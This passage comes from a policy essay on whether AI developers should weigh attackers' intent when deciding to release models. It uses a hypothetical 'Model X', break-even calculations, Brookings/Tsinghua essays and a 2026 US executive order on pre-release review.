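The main attraction of counting intent is that the developer can compare harm with benefit. If Model X also helped defenders prevent $1.5 billion in damage, it would do more good than harm in hacking, even though the gangs' row fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, allows for this kind of result. According to Tse and colleagues, it says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of publishing weights. But Zhang notes that it also warns that the baseline for added risk is hard to set. The report's definition of misuse covers people who "deliberately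 use AI systems to cause harm", so it uses intent to separate misuse from accidents, but it doesn't distinguish a thief from a mass murderer.

Any error in estimating intent carries into the result, adding to the usual problems with multiplying scores. A developer can reduce this problem by working backwards from the cut-off. For the small groups, 10 deaths a year divided by 0.002 × 10,000 gives a break-even rate of 0.5 attempts a year. The developer then only has to judge whether such groups make more than one attempt every two years, which is much easier than estimating the exact rate.

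Counting intent stops working when the possible harm is large enough. If a successful attack would kill 10 million people, the break-even rate falls to 0.0005 attempts a year, or one every 2,000 years. No intelligence service can tell that apart from one every 200 years. The worst-case rule is better here, because any estimate of intent that seemed to justify the release would be a guess.

The worst-case rule is also better when a developer loses little by being cautious. If it can delay publication for a month while its partners run more tests, it doesn't need to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic.

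### Using intent to set the margin of safety

A developer could instead keep using capability thresholds but make them stricter for attackers with worse intent. For Model X, it could lower the biology threshold from 1 point to 0.1 for any attacker who wants mass death. The small groups' gain of 0.2 points would then exceed the threshold.

Tse and colleagues, who already want a lower danger threshold for open models, weigh the model's capabilities, the likely sources of threat and the conditions of use against society's ability to withstand harm. They then make an overall judgement, without a formula, and place the model in one of three zones. A developer publishes a green model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. Intent would fit under sources of threat, and evidence that small groups were trying to start epidemics could move Model X from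 green to yellow.

The table compares the results for Model X.

| Attackers and harm | Tiers alone | Expected harm | Wider margin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong states, sabotage | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gangs, extortion | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Amateurs, extortion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Trained biologists, epidemic | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Small groups, epidemic | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

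If intent ratings can only make the margin stricter, a developer that wrongly rates intent as low is no worse off than if it had used tiers alone. However, a low rating can't get a harmless release approved, so the trained biologists' row still fails. The wider margin is more practical than the worst-case rule because it allows some small gains, such as 0.01 points for small groups.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

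An attacker's chances of success also depend on where it operates. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (January 2026) contains four essays by Kyle Chan, Michael O'Hanlon, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, who are American and Chinese members of a dialogue that Brookings and a Tsinghua University centre have run since 2019. All four want the United States and China to cooperate against terrorists, criminals and others who might misuse AI.

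The argument that risk depends on the setting is mainly Qi's. Qi says governments should worry about "contextual risk" as well as capability, and lists five things that combine to produce it:

- how much AI adds to the attacker's existing skills
- how fast and how widely the harm can spread
- how hard it is to identify the attacker
- whether AI is combined with another sensitive field, such as biology
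- gaps in regulation and in police cooperation across borders

Qi thinks biological design tools are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. In the Model X example, a small group in such a place might have a 1% chance of success instead of 0.3%. This is a good reason not to judge a model by its test scores alone. But Qi doesn't list motive as a factor. Qi assumes the actors are malicious, and capability tiers rest on much the same assumption.

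The others say more about remedies. Chan proposes common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't pick whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards, and a hotline in case someone disguises an attack as coming from the other country. O'Hanlon supports sharing information and basic standards but doubts they will be enough, since laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than missile sites. Zheng thinks AI spreads too easily for two countries to contain and wants them to start a wider agreement through the United Nations. None of the four works out what this means for publishing a particular model.

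### Who could rate intent?

A developer's misuse team could supply part of the rating. It sees what people try to do on the company's service, so it could make a decent estimate of intent for extortion, which thousands of people attempt. It would struggle to estimate intent to cause an epidemic, because it might see only a handful of worrying conversations a year and couldn't easily tell someone planning an attack from a novelist researching one.

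Chan's essay proposes that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including their prompts, patterns of behaviour and likely intended outcomes. This would help developers in both countries by giving them a larger sample. Neither government is likely to report hackers who work for it, though, so developers would learn little about states from the sample.

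Governments have better sources than developers do, and could help developers without revealing them. A government could tell developers that it expects fewer than one attempted biological attack a year, or between one and ten, just as Britain publishes a threat level without the intelligence behind it. A developer that knows its break-even rate would need little more than this estimate to decide whether to release a model.

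### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US government has begun reviewing some models before release, with the aim of measuring their capability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

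The order doesn't direct the NSA to consider who might use a model or why, although the agency probably knows more about hostile hackers than any AI company does. The benchmark also leaves out biology, so for Model X it wouldn't cover either of the rows where the two reviews disagree. The order addresses attackers' intent only where it directs prosecutors to give priority to people who have already used AI to break into computers.

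The order does require one judgement about intent, because the government and developers are supposed to choose "trusted partners" for early access, and trusting a partner means expecting it not to misuse the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no public criteria exist for choosing these partners.

The government soon went beyond voluntary testing, as the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

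The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers can submit closed models, but nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The framework therefore left out the releases that nobody can reverse. About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models. It isn't clear whether that happened. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

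The government has kept the text secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain it. On October 30 officials replied that they had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One was a seven-page framework dated July 31. The NSA has a key role in the testing, but its deputy director wouldn't say which companies take part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Attackers' intent may be a factor in the secret text, but the order didn't call for that.

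Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that whatever triggers a review, the government should also consider how the developer plans to release the model, including whether it will publish the weights. Considering the release plan would fix the most obvious gap. The NSA could go further and add intent without publishing anything secret, by giving developers a broad range for each kind of attack.

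### Could a developer bend the rating?

A company that wants to publish Model X could lower its estimate for small groups from 2 attempts a year to 0.4. The estimate of added deaths would then fall from 40 to 8, and the row would pass. Nobody could prove 0.4 wrong. This is a serious objection to counting intent, because the company profits from the release and strangers bear most of the risk.

Developers can also skew capability reviews, by choosing weak testers or a flattering baseline. Zhang says it is unclear whether companies' safety policies would hold up under pressure. But the risk of a skewed review is greater when intent counts, because other people can try to reproduce the results of a capability test, which they can't do with a guess about intent.

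A developer could reduce the incentive to rate intent low in several ways. It could use intent only to tighten thresholds, so that a low rating would gain it nothing. It could record its estimate of intent before seeing the test results, as Zhang recommends for attacker profiles. Or it could publish the break-even rate and let others argue about whether the true rate is higher. For example, if the developer wrote that it expects fewer than one group every two years to try an attack, anyone who knew of three such groups could say so.

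### Would the rating become political?

A government that rates intent could exaggerate the threat from countries it dislikes or play down the threat from friendly ones. It could also use a secret rating to hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. The Center for American Progress worries about similar abuses under the current system. It says the administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, and it notes that the administration is already fighting Anthropic in court.

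These fears are reasonable, but they arose under a system built to measure hacking ability. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Omitting attackers' intent from the order evidently didn't keep politics out. Secrecy and the lack of fixed criteria seem to be the bigger problem, and a secret intent rating would make it worse.

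A government could limit favouritism by rating kinds of attacker, such as small groups that want mass death, without naming countries or companies, and by applying the same published rating to every developer. A determined president could still show favouritism, but it would be easier to spot.

### Can outsiders check it?

Outsiders can't check a rating that rests on secret intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related complaint about the hacking benchmark, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their staff could review intent ratings too. The public would still have to trust them, but someone outside the agency would have looked at the evidence.

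Governments could also score past ratings against what happened, as the Canadian researchers did with intelligence forecasts. This would work well for extortion, because police learn of many attempts every year. It would take longer for the small groups, with about two attempts a year, and some attempts would never be discovered. It would hardly work for the trained biologists, because a forecast of 0.01 attempts a year means one attempt a century. Ten years without an attempt would be almost as likely if the true rate were three times as high. A developer would be unwise to publish a model based on that forecast alone.
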